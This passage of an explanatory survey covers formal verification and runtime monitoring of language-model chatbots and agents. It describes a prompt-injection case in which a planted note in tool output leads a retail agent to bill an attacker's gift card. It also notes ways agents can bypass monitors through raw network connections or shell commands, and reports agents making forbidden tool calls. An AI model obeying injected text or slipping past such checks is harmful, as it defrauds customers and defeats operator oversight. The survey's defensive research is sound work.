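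where each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. The certificate assumes nothing about the filter's internal structure, but it is only as good as the filter's detection of unaltered requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this at 92 percent with Llama 2 on 520 harmful requests and 100 percent with a trained DistilBERT classifier on 120. Zero misses in 120 requests leaves room for a miss rate of about 2.5 percent on similar requests, at 95 percent confidence.

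These detection figures don't fall as $d$ grows. The price appears in computing time and in false alarms, because each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless message. The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a message of 100 tokens and $d = 20$:

| Added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

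With DistilBERT, the procedure correctly passed 98 percent of safe prompts for blocks of up to 30 tokens and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested at most six scattered tokens, which already took 28 seconds. When they checked only a random 30 percent of the versions, they caught more than 90 percent of attacks with added endings, but this method has no certificate.

The same procedure could protect a classifier that recognises the robot question. If the classifier flags "Are you a robot?", erase-and-check would still flag the question after any short addition. It could also wrongly flag "Are you sure a robot did it?", which becomes the robot question when three scattered words are erased. Like the proofs against word substitutions, the certificate doesn't cover free rewordings, because the altered request has to contain all the original words in order.

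### A bound on replies for every prompt

Filters on the input cannot bound what the model writes. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound the output of systems that should stay within one subject, such as customer-support bots. Their method, VALID, uses a second, smaller model trained only on text about that subject. The main model drafts a reply $y$ to the message $x$, and the system sends it only if

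$$L(y \mid x) \;\le\; C \cdot G(y)$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the main model writes $y$, and $G$ is the probability that the smaller model does. The allowance $C$ grows with the length of the reply. If the system makes one draft per message, it sends $y$ with probability at most $C \cdot G(y)$. The smaller model does not take the message as input, so this limit holds for every message an attacker could write.

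A bank's support bot would then be very unlikely to send any particular poem. But the limit applies to each possible reply separately, and there are so many poems that the chance of sending one of them could be much higher. The limit also gives little protection against a false statement on the right subject, such as a wrong interest rate, because the smaller model may assign it a fairly high probability.

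### Adding up the probabilities of replies

At each step, a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A program with access to these probabilities can bound the probability of a bad reply to a given prompt without sampling error.

Suppose a user asks "Are you a robot?" and the property is that the reply doesn't deny it. All replies together have a probability of 1. The program keeps a list of unfinished replies and extends the most probable one with each run of the model:

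| Run of the model | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Yes" 0.70, "No" 0.20, "I" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| After "Yes" | Reply ends: 0.63, acceptable | 0.63 | 1 |
| After "No" | Reply ends: 0.10, a denial | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The lower bound is the total probability of finished replies that satisfy the property. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of finished replies that violate it. The gap of 0.27 is the probability of unfinished replies, such as those that begin with "No" and continue. This is branch and bound again, applied to beginnings of replies instead of regions of inputs. Both bounds are valid no matter when the program stops.

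Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *BEAVER*. They prove that extending the most probable unfinished reply first resolves all replies above a given probability with the fewest runs of the model. To save memory, their program drops unlikely tokens but still counts them as undecided. The property can be any deterministic program that reads the reply.

The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The toxicity test used 300 prompts, each combining a request to continue a provocative text with a system prompt designed to encourage harmful output. A classifier checked replies of up to 32 tokens. The table counts prompts by the proved probability of a toxic reply.

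| Model | Above 10 percent | At most 10 percent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because their sampling program also had to produce bounds without any uncertainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. Its budget allowed at least 78 replies per prompt. If most of those were toxic, a Clopper–Pearson interval would easily have shown a rate above 10 percent. The new method mainly adds certainty about each prompt and a way to prove some prompts safe.

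The prompts were themselves a random sample, so the two kinds of bound can be combined. With 95 percent confidence, at least 83 percent of the prompts in the toxicity distribution are risky for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, compared with at least 14 percent for Qwen3-4B. Undecided prompts count as not risky here, so the true shares may be higher.

Long replies are the main obstacle. If a model gives each token of its reply a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole reply falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens, and the program in this test stopped at that threshold. It can still prove a violation that occurs near the start of such a reply, but it cannot prove the reply safe. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought first, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and bounded only the answer that follows each one. In a test of secure programming, the code drafted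 in the chain often passed the check, but for 22 percent of those chains with one model and 49 percent with another, the method proved that the final answer had a more than 10 percent chance of being insecure.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful replies that are too rare to appear in a sample. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies to the prompt and subtract the average internal activations of the harmless group from those of the harmful group. The difference gives a harmful direction, and the search favours probable unfinished replies whose activations point that way. A poor choice of direction weakens the bound but keeps it sound, as a poor choice of slopes does in bound propagation. The program counts every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful.

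In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and, at one setting, gave a range of 0 to 10 percent for the probability of one. The search proved that the probability is at least 0.0000013. For a request about explosives, the best bound for the model phi-4 was about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. If that were the true rate, a service that received a billion such requests a day would produce a harmful reply about once a century.

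The method can therefore prove that a harmful reply is possible, but never that a model is safe, and the range it leaves is wide. The upper limits from sampling are high partly because the sampling budget was so small. The 26 percent limit for phi-4 is based on only 12 replies, and a few thousand would have lowered it to about 0.1 percent.

Faults in the program that defines harm also affect the results of both methods. In another of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the user asks for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the program counts a reply as harmful if it names any of three tools, including Scapy, a common package for analysing network traffic. It would flag a reply that only advised against using Scapy for this purpose, but miss one that explained the break-in using tools outside those three.

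## Translating a chatbot's answer into logic and checking it with a solver

Many businesses have written policies that define a bad reply much better than a list of forbidden tool names does. For example, the right answer to a customer's question about a refund should follow from the airline's refund policy. If a language model translates the policy and the chatbot's answer into logic, an SMT solver can determine whether the answer follows from the policy. Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalisation.

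The best-documented commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), advertised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, and its full-release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees". In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, the engineers who built the service, report that at its strictest setting it wrongly approved about 0.6 percent of the answers they gave it. This error rate is compatible with the guarantee, which covers only the solver's step, because errors can occur earlier, when the answer is translated into logic.

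### From a written policy to a policy model

An and colleagues explain the method with an invented policy for a park:

- Admission costs 50 dollars, or 75 percent of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40 percent discount, but any discount adds a processing fee of 10 dollars.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits worth 1 dollar each, which they buy in packs of five for 3 dollars. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent.
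- A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense.

A language model turns the document into a policy model. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the policy model contains logical rules, a list of variables and, if needed, custom types. For example, the variable `isLowSeason` is either true or false, and one rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee when it is true. Rules can use arithmetic, true-or-false values and named categories, but not "for all" or "there exists". Policies written for people seldom need these in any complicated form.

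For a long document, the program splits the text into passages and has the language model translate each one. If a translation contains an error such as malformed syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again. The program then compares the embeddings of the variables and merges those that seem to mean the same thing. A wrong merge would change the meaning of every rule that uses either variable. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which is a lot for a person to read.

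People can vet the policy model before anyone relies on it. A program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read the rules in the solver's language or as English sentences built from fixed templates, so that no language model can introduce errors. They can also write test questions with known answers. A failed test could come from the policy model or from the translation of the question, so the solver also generates test cases directly from the rules. Its results on these are certain, so if an expert disagrees with one, the fault is in the policy model.

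The refund policy of the airline Ryanair shows the kind of error that vetting finds. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, and a later passage lists exceptions. The language model turned both into rules without exceptions:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

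A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated would be both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver determined that no such passenger could exist under the policy and returned the two conflicting rules. Vetting also showed that the policy itself was ambiguous, because it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

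This vetting took several person-hours. On 62 test cases, it reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 percent. The evidence is thin, because only about a third of the cases were new to the people doing the vetting. Even if all had been new, zero wrong approvals in 62 cases would be compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

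### Four results from the solver

Suppose a senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. A language model translates the exchange into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$, using the variables of the policy model $M$. Here $P$ is "the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and the visitor has 35.40 dollars", and $C$ is "entry is not allowed".

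The solver then compares $C$ with the rules. In the table, $\models$ ("entails") means that any variable values that make the left side true also make the right side true.

| Result | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | $M \wedge P \models \neg C$ | The answer must be false |
| Valid | $M \wedge P \models C$ | The answer must be true |
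| Satisfiable | $M \wedge P \not\models C$ and $M \wedge P \not\models \neg C$ | The answer could be either |

As with networks, the solver looks for a counterexample. The answer is valid if no assignment of values satisfies $M$, $P$ and $\neg C$ together. The check for impossible premises has to come first, because contradictory premises would make any answer valid.

For the first three results, the service returns the rules that led to the result, so another program can check the reasoning. For "satisfiable", it returns one assignment that makes the answer true and one that makes it false.

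### Why 35.40 dollars can be enough

The chatbot's answer looks right if the visitor ignores credits. The table gives the price in dollars with and without them.

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| After the senior discount | 22.50 (40% off) | 28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | 32.50 | 38.125 |
| Amount covered by credits | 0 | 15 |
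| Remaining cash payment | 32.50 | 23.125 |
| Cash plus the price of the credits | 32.50 | 32.125 |
| With 10% tax | 35.75 | 35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. Credits lower the discount, but 15 of them cost only 9 dollars, which brings the total just below 35.40 dollars. No other number works, because ten credits leave the price at 37.54 dollars and 20 would cover more than half of the fee, which is not allowed. The answer "not enough" is therefore satisfiable but does not follow from the policy. An and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the answer. Both called it valid and dismissed credits without working out the price. Newer models would probably do better on a calculation this short.

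The solver's result is exact for the rules it receives, but those rules depend on what "final admission" means. The policy model includes the processing fee, so half of 38.125 dollars allows 15 credits. If the phrase meant the price before that fee, half of 28.125 dollars would allow only ten, and the chatbot's answer would be valid. Both readings are reasonable, and the solver cannot determine which is correct because its input does not include the English text.

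A language model first has to translate the chatbot's answer into logic, for example by deciding whether "I'm Anna from the support team" counts as a claim to be human. Everything after that step can be proved, but the translation itself can't be, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what an English sentence means. Developers can only measure how often translations are right.

A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables can express, as AWS warns in its documentation. If a reply correctly grants a refund and also promises a free hotel room, but the policy model has no variable for hotels, the proof covers only the refund. The service may flag the untranslated part, but the chatbot's designers have to decide what to do with it. AWS also says that the service works only in US English and does not detect irrelevant replies or attempts to manipulate the model through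 its input.

### Ten wrong approvals out of 179

To catch translation errors, the service has three language models translate each exchange independently. A solver compares their translations by meaning, so "at least 50 dollars" and "not less than 50 dollars" count as the same. The confidence in a claim "if $P$, then $C$" is the share of translations that entail it without contradicting $P$. By default, all three must agree; otherwise, the service reports the translation as ambiguous.

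An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Of the pairs, 377 were valid. They made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing "yes" to "no". They ran each pair through the service three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models first.

The main measure is the soundness rate, which is one minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer. This is very different from soundness in formal verification, where a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Recall is the share of valid answers that a method approves. The judges in the table are language models that read the document and classify the answer directly.

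| Method | Soundness rate | Recall | Approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three of three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 (5.6%) |
| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 205 | 14 (6.8%) |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 (7.8%) |
| Three judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 (7.6%) |
| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.9% | 35.4% | 435 | 35 (8.0%) |
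| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 671 | 49 (7.3%) |

At the strictest setting, the service had a soundness rate of 99.4 percent, but 5.6 percent of its approvals were wrong. The soundness rate counts every rejection as a success, including the 962 times the service failed to approve a valid answer, so a program that approved nothing would score 100 percent.

The language-model judges have nearly as low a share of wrong approvals as Amazon's service, and they approve many more valid answers. If the 671 approvals of the judge with extended thinking were randomly cut to 179, about 13 of those would be wrong, which gives a soundness rate of 99.2 percent, above the 99 percent target that An and colleagues set. Randomly cutting the service's own single-translation approvals to 179 would leave about 14 wrong ones. Requiring three translations to agree left ten, which is slightly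 better than discarding approvals at random.

The test is also too small to show that the soundness rate exceeds 99 percent for similar questions. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. If the decisions were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 percent, but each pair appears three times, so the real limit is higher.

### The case for rejecting most correct answers

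An and colleagues deliberately chose low recall because they designed the service for regulated industries, where mistakenly telling a customer "you qualify at 0% interest" can do real harm, especially if a chatbot repeats it thousands of times. Answers the service doesn't approve can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human. They prefer the soundness rate to the share of wrong approvals because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

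This argument is stronger for a chatbot that gives valid answers more often than the two thirds in the test, as a good chatbot should. If 95 percent of its answers were valid and the service made errors at the same rates as in the test, only about 0.6 percent of approved answers would be wrong, but the service would still approve only one answer in seven. An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by simple rules may not resemble chatbots' mistakes, so the rates could differ in practice. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

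Revision can recover some of the lost answers. In a test on policies from six businesses, a language model used the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers, and the share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, where the two assignments show which condition is missing. For the park, the chatbot could add "unless you buy 15 credits". Ambiguous translations were much harder to fix because the fault was often in the policy model.

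However, the service decided which revised answers counted as valid, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the main test questions, the share of approved answers rose from 10.5 to 23.6 percent after up to ten rounds of revision. An and colleagues gave the final answers to three language-model judges, which did not confirm about 43 percent of those the service had approved. The judges also make mistakes, so the share of approved answers that were wrong may differ from 43 percent. The 14 questions that the documents cannot answer provide a more independent check. The service eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the other methods each approved answers to between nine and 14.

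### Logic-LM and LINC

Using a language model to translate a problem and a solver to reason about it was a well-established approach by 2023. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model writes the problem in symbolic form, a solver finds the answer, and a last step turns the answer back into English. According to the paper, the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *LINC* (2023) uses a theorem prover for first-order logic and takes a majority vote over the results of several translations. Its mistakes differed from those of language models that reason step by step in words, which suggests that combining the two methods could help.

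Both methods translate the background text again for each question, so nobody can vet the rules in advance. Amazon's service compares the translated formulas themselves, but LINC compares only their results, and two translations with different errors can give the same result.

In An and colleagues' test, Logic-LM failed to produce a verdict in 1,149 of the 1,689 decisions and LINC in 696. One in 76 of LINC's approvals was wrong. LINC's soundness rate of 99.9 percent was higher than that of Amazon's service, but its recall was only 6.6 percent.

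The older methods seem to depend heavily on how well a text fits their format. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with two recent language models. On questions about contracts, Logic-LM scored zero with both models and LINC scored 16 and 0.2 percent, while the same models scored about 80 percent by reasoning in words. On medical calculations, Logic-LM beat reasoning in words with both models.

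### Controlling which premises reach the solver

A solver doesn't check whether its premises are true, so a false premise can lead to a wrong answer. A language model can even write the desired conclusion into the premises. Li and colleagues prevent this by restricting the vocabulary the model can use for premises. Under a rule that grants a refund for denied boarding, for example, the model may add "boarding was denied" as a fact but not "a refund is due", which has to be derived from the rule.

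Their system also checks each proposed fact against the source text and records every step from the facts to the answer. They prove that each answer follows from the admitted facts if the program that checks the steps is sound. Whether the facts match the text depends on a source checker, which in the contract experiment was another call to a language model.

In that experiment, a DeepSeek model translated each question twice, and both translations led to the same wrong answer in 252 cases. Checking the facts against the contract stopped 63 of these answers, along with 51 correct ones. With the Seed model, the check stopped eight of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using a solver at all. On 240 legal questions that require several steps, a solver with a single unchecked translation got 98.8 percent right, compared with 87.9 percent for the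 best method without a solver. The complete system scored 97.1 percent because it declined to answer seven questions, but it got the other 233 right.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on voting that is relevant to Amazon's three translations. If a model consistently misreads a share $\beta$ of the questions and makes only independent slips on the others, the share of wrong answers approaches $\beta$, not zero, as the number of votes grows. Using several different models, as Amazon does, should reduce the number of shared misreadings, but the models could still all misread an unclear sentence in the same way.

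### A language model as the source of facts

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's own knowledge instead of translating a document. To check a basic statement such as "Valium is addictive", the reasoner prompts the model twice, once to verify the statement and once to refute it. The model can succeed at one, both or neither, and succeeding at both produces a contradiction. In ordinary logic a single contradiction makes everything provable, so the paper uses a paraconsistent logic, which prevents this.

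Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner stays sound and complete with these answers, assuming that each answer stays fixed and the question's wording matches the formula. A sound logic draws correct conclusions from any assignment of truth values, so it would remain sound even if the answers were random. They say that their theorems do not concern the quality of the answers, which they measured separately. On two sets of factual questions, the strongest models they tested gave a clear verdict 58 to 59 percent of the time. On the questions that got a clear verdict, the models' F1 score, averaged over true and false statements, was 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when they had to judge every statement in one step. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

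The method could help vet rules, because it can find ones that are false but do not contradict each other. Allen and colleagues built a set of rules about medicines that included deliberate errors, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 statements, and GPT-4o's answers exposed 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids. This works for well-known drugs, but a language model has no independent knowledge of a company's refund rules.

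### Rules as code, as advice and as a check on the input

Some policies are hard to state in the restricted logic that solvers handle, such as a rule that a support chatbot must escalate a conversation when the user has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles such policies into ordinary Python programs. Each program extracts parts of the conversation, uses a small language model to answer narrow questions about them, and combines the answers. During development, stronger models look for cases where the program departs from the policy, and a "teacher" model that reads the full policy decides whether each case is a real departure.

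This method doesn't prove anything, and Mazza and Levi say that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy. The practical results are still good. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the programs scored 78 to 87 percent on four tasks, compared with 38 to 60 percent when the model was given only the policy. The programs are also more consistent. On one task, 5 to 7 percent of their verdicts changed at least once in five runs with two open-weight models, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro when those models judged directly. This gives an operator much of the predictability of a formal check, but a program can still return the same wrong verdict on every run.

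A formal policy guarantees nothing unless a program enforces it. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) use Amazon's service to write accounting rules in logic, but put the rules into the language model's instructions as guidance. The full system answered 94.7 percent of a set of financial questions correctly, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. Although the V in the name stands for "verified", no solver checks the answers, so the system proves nothing about them.

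In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) apply logic before the language model writes anything. Their system helps an expert write reports on damaged medical devices. One rule requires the device's category, together with either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party involved. The system checks such rules with a tableau method, which splits a formula into its alternatives and tests each one. If every alternative fails, the system doesn't start the language model. In tests, this step caught every missing requirement.

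The guarantee covers the input, but the finished report gets weaker checks. The system compares dates, identifiers and numbers in the report with those in the source, and compares whole statements by the similarity of their embeddings. It caught 83 percent of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 72 percent of invented statements. The comparison of dates, numbers and identifiers is exact, but the system finds them with handwritten patterns and cannot compare any that the patterns miss.

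### Checking a trip after an agent has booked it

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews what an agent has done, including actions such as bookings. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts to check. An ordinary program reads some of these facts from structured records, and the language model supplies the rest. The model also writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof system, and the SMT solver Z3 checks them.

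In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for 450 dollars that lands on 16 March and a hotel for 300 dollars from 15 March. The system checks two conditions:

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

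The check correctly rejects the trip, but the second condition does not match the user's request. A hotel stay starting on 20 March would satisfy it, even though the traveller would have no room for four nights. The proof would still be valid, because the error is in the translation into logic.

Once the facts are fixed values, checking these conditions is simple arithmetic that any program could do. The paper argues that Python checks are weaker because they cover only particular cases, but FormalJudge also checks one particular trip. FormalJudge agreed with the reference verdicts more often than a language model that wrote its own Python checks, by an average of 10, 5 and 19 percentage points on three benchmarks. The careful division into simple facts probably explains more of this advantage than the proof system does. The reference verdicts came from a vote among three language models,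 so the scores measure agreement with the kind of judge that the paper describes as unreliable. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the model inside FormalJudge in this test.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to dividing up the request and extracting facts from the record, the two steps that use a language model. Extraction errors don't arise for flight prices and hotel booking dates, because the booking system records them in fixed fields that a program can read exactly.

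## Checking each action of a dialogue agent against formal rules

FormalJudge reviews a trip after the agent has booked it. A runtime monitor, a program that enforces formal rules, can check a booking before it is made. The language model only produces text, which an ordinary program has to read before calling the booking system. The monitor can block any proposed call that breaks a rule.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial monitor of this kind in March. It blocks every tool call by default, and customers write rules in a language called Cedar to permit some calls and forbid others. A program can analyse these rules before anyone uses them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone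 then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive, although it is longer and looks stricter, because it now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items.

Cedar has no stateful operations, so a rule can't itself check what was said earlier in the conversation. Customer service often needs rules that depend on earlier turns, for example that the customer must have agreed to a charge before the agent makes it.

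### A retail exchange, call by call

LeanGuard, the checker by Sankar and colleagues, keeps a history and can apply rules to it. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. In their main example, a customer wants to exchange an item for one with a different price. When the agent looks something up, the tool's output contains a planted note that names a gift card and claims that the customer has approved it. The agent relies on the note and proposes an exchange that bills the price difference to the gift card, which belongs to the attacker.

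LeanGuard treats the proposed call as untrusted data. An adapter, ordinary code written for the shop, reads the current state of the order and account from the shop's database. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the note doesn't affect the decision. The table shows the main rules that apply.

| Rule | Source of the fact | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is one the agent may use | Policy | Met | Met |
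| The order belongs to this customer | Database | Met | Met |
| The agent has read the order's status | History | Met | Met |
| The payment method is on the account | Database | Not met | Met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | Confirmation record | Not met | Met |

LeanGuard denies the first call and returns the failed rules with a hint to ask the customer. The customer confirms on a separate screen, the agent proposes the exchange again, and LeanGuard allows it. The confirmation applies only to these arguments and this state of the order, and the agent can use it only once. LeanGuard also records the call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation even if the shop's system fails to respond.

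The first rule in the table is a permit, and the others are requirements. A policy can also contain forbids, which block an action outright, such as erasing an audit log. The decision combines them:

$$\text{allow} \iff (\text{some permit holds}) \wedge (\text{all requirements hold}) \wedge (\text{no forbid holds}) \wedge (\text{no error})$$

Without the last condition, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" could pass by default when the database returns no order status.

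### Rules about the past

LeanGuard has three operators for rules about the history. "Previous $p$" is true if $p$ held at the preceding relevant event. "Once $p$" is true if $p$ held at some earlier event, which is enough to express that the agent has read the order. "$p$ since $q$" is true if $q$ happened and $p$ has held ever since. At event $t$, this means:

$$\text{for some } s \le t,\quad q(s) \text{ holds, and } p(u) \text{ holds for every } u \text{ with } s < u \le t$$

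A rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events about the same customer, conversation or order.

Researchers used temporal rules on chatbots before language models took over the field. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, monitored chatbots that sort each message into one of a few intents and choose from replies and actions that a developer wrote. Their chatbot places objects on a simulated factory floor. One specification says that the user must not add an object where there already is one. With its event names written out in English, it reads:

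```
AddObject = { let x, y;
    (user asks to add an object at x, y)
    (chatbot confirms that it added the object)
    ((no request to add an object at x, y)*  and  AddObject) }
```

The star stands for any number of events. After each confirmed addition, the rest of the conversation must contain no second request for the same position. It must also satisfy AddObject itself, so the rule applies to the next object too. Under the specification as written, a position stays occupied even after the user removes the object. "Since" can express a more useful rule, that the chatbot may add an object only at an unoccupied position, where a position is occupied if an object has been added there and there has been no removal since.

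Only one of the two versions of this monitor can stop a wrong action before it happens. The version for Rasa, an open-source chatbot framework, needs about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration, but it detects a wrong action only after the chatbot has carried it out. This delay is acceptable on a simulated factory floor, but not when the chatbot issues a refund. The version for Google's Dialogflow routes every message through an extra program, which can replace a forbidden action with an error message before the action runs.

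Both versions check the intents that a classifier recognised, not the user's words. If the classifier mistakes the left side of the floor for the right, the monitor checks the wrong position. Another specification from Gatti and colleagues requires classifier confidence above 60 percent, which reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out. They left generative chatbots, which may have no intents to monitor, for future work. LeanGuard avoids the problem by monitoring tool calls, which have a fixed format even when a language model writes them.

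### The theorem and its two conditions

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their rules separately, in an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They then proved, for every policy and every history, that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy under this definition. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so the monitor doesn't have to prove anything while a customer waits.

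The theorem protects the shop only if the monitor receives true facts and no consequential call bypasses it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states the same conditions for its monitor, FORGE, and calls them faithful observation and complete mediation.

The facts that these rules depend on can be hard to obtain reliably. One of AWS's example rules forbids a refund more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the arguments of the proposed call, which the language model wrote. If the model gets the date wrong, a late refund could pass the check unless the refund tool looks up the date itself. LeanGuard's adapter reads such facts from the database. Consent is harder to verify because the customer may give it in conversation. In the LeanGuard experiments, a separate call to a language model stood in for the confirmation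 screen, and it sometimes recorded an approval without the payment limit that the customer had set. The theorem guarantees only that an unused confirmation record exists.

The other condition fails if the agent can act without going through the checker. FORGE intercepts tool calls and web requests made through standard libraries, but code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it. A general command line is a similar problem, because one command can do almost anything. LeanGuard can't determine the effect of most such commands, so it blocks them, and did so 2,728 times in one set of experiments.

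### Stopping forbidden calls, and the cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer contacts a shop, an airline or a telephone company, each with a written policy. A language model drafted formal rules from the parts of these policies that concern tool calls, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. The final set had 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks.

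| | No monitor | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Conversations flagged by a language-model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the theorem, since LeanGuard enforces the same rules that define a forbidden call. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2 percent. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had consented.

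With feedback, the overall drop in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in retail looks real. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model with four runs per task, retail success fell from 86.9 to 75.0 percent. One reason may be that LeanGuard lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the written policy. This rule blocked 158 calls.

Feedback helped mainly because agents often repeated a call that was refused without explanation. When LeanGuard reported which rule a call had failed, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of times agents met the missing requirement and got the action approved rose from 34 to 48.

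Gaps in the formal rules' coverage of the written policy explain only some of the judge's remaining complaints. The judge flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed, and 108 of these fall under rules that the researchers had formalised. In 71 of those cases, the judge disputed whether the customer had consented. In the other 37, it lacked facts that LeanGuard had, for example that a phone line really was abroad when the agent switched on roaming. Only 69 of the flagged calls changed something and fall outside the formal rules, such as handing a customer over to a human too early, and the written policy doesn't regulate all of those either.

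Stronger models may lose less task success, or even gain. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. The gains came from tasks where FORGE had refused at least one call, which suggests that these models used the refusal to correct a mistake before it reached the database. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.2 gaining 14.5 points on the airline tasks and Gemini losing 1.5.

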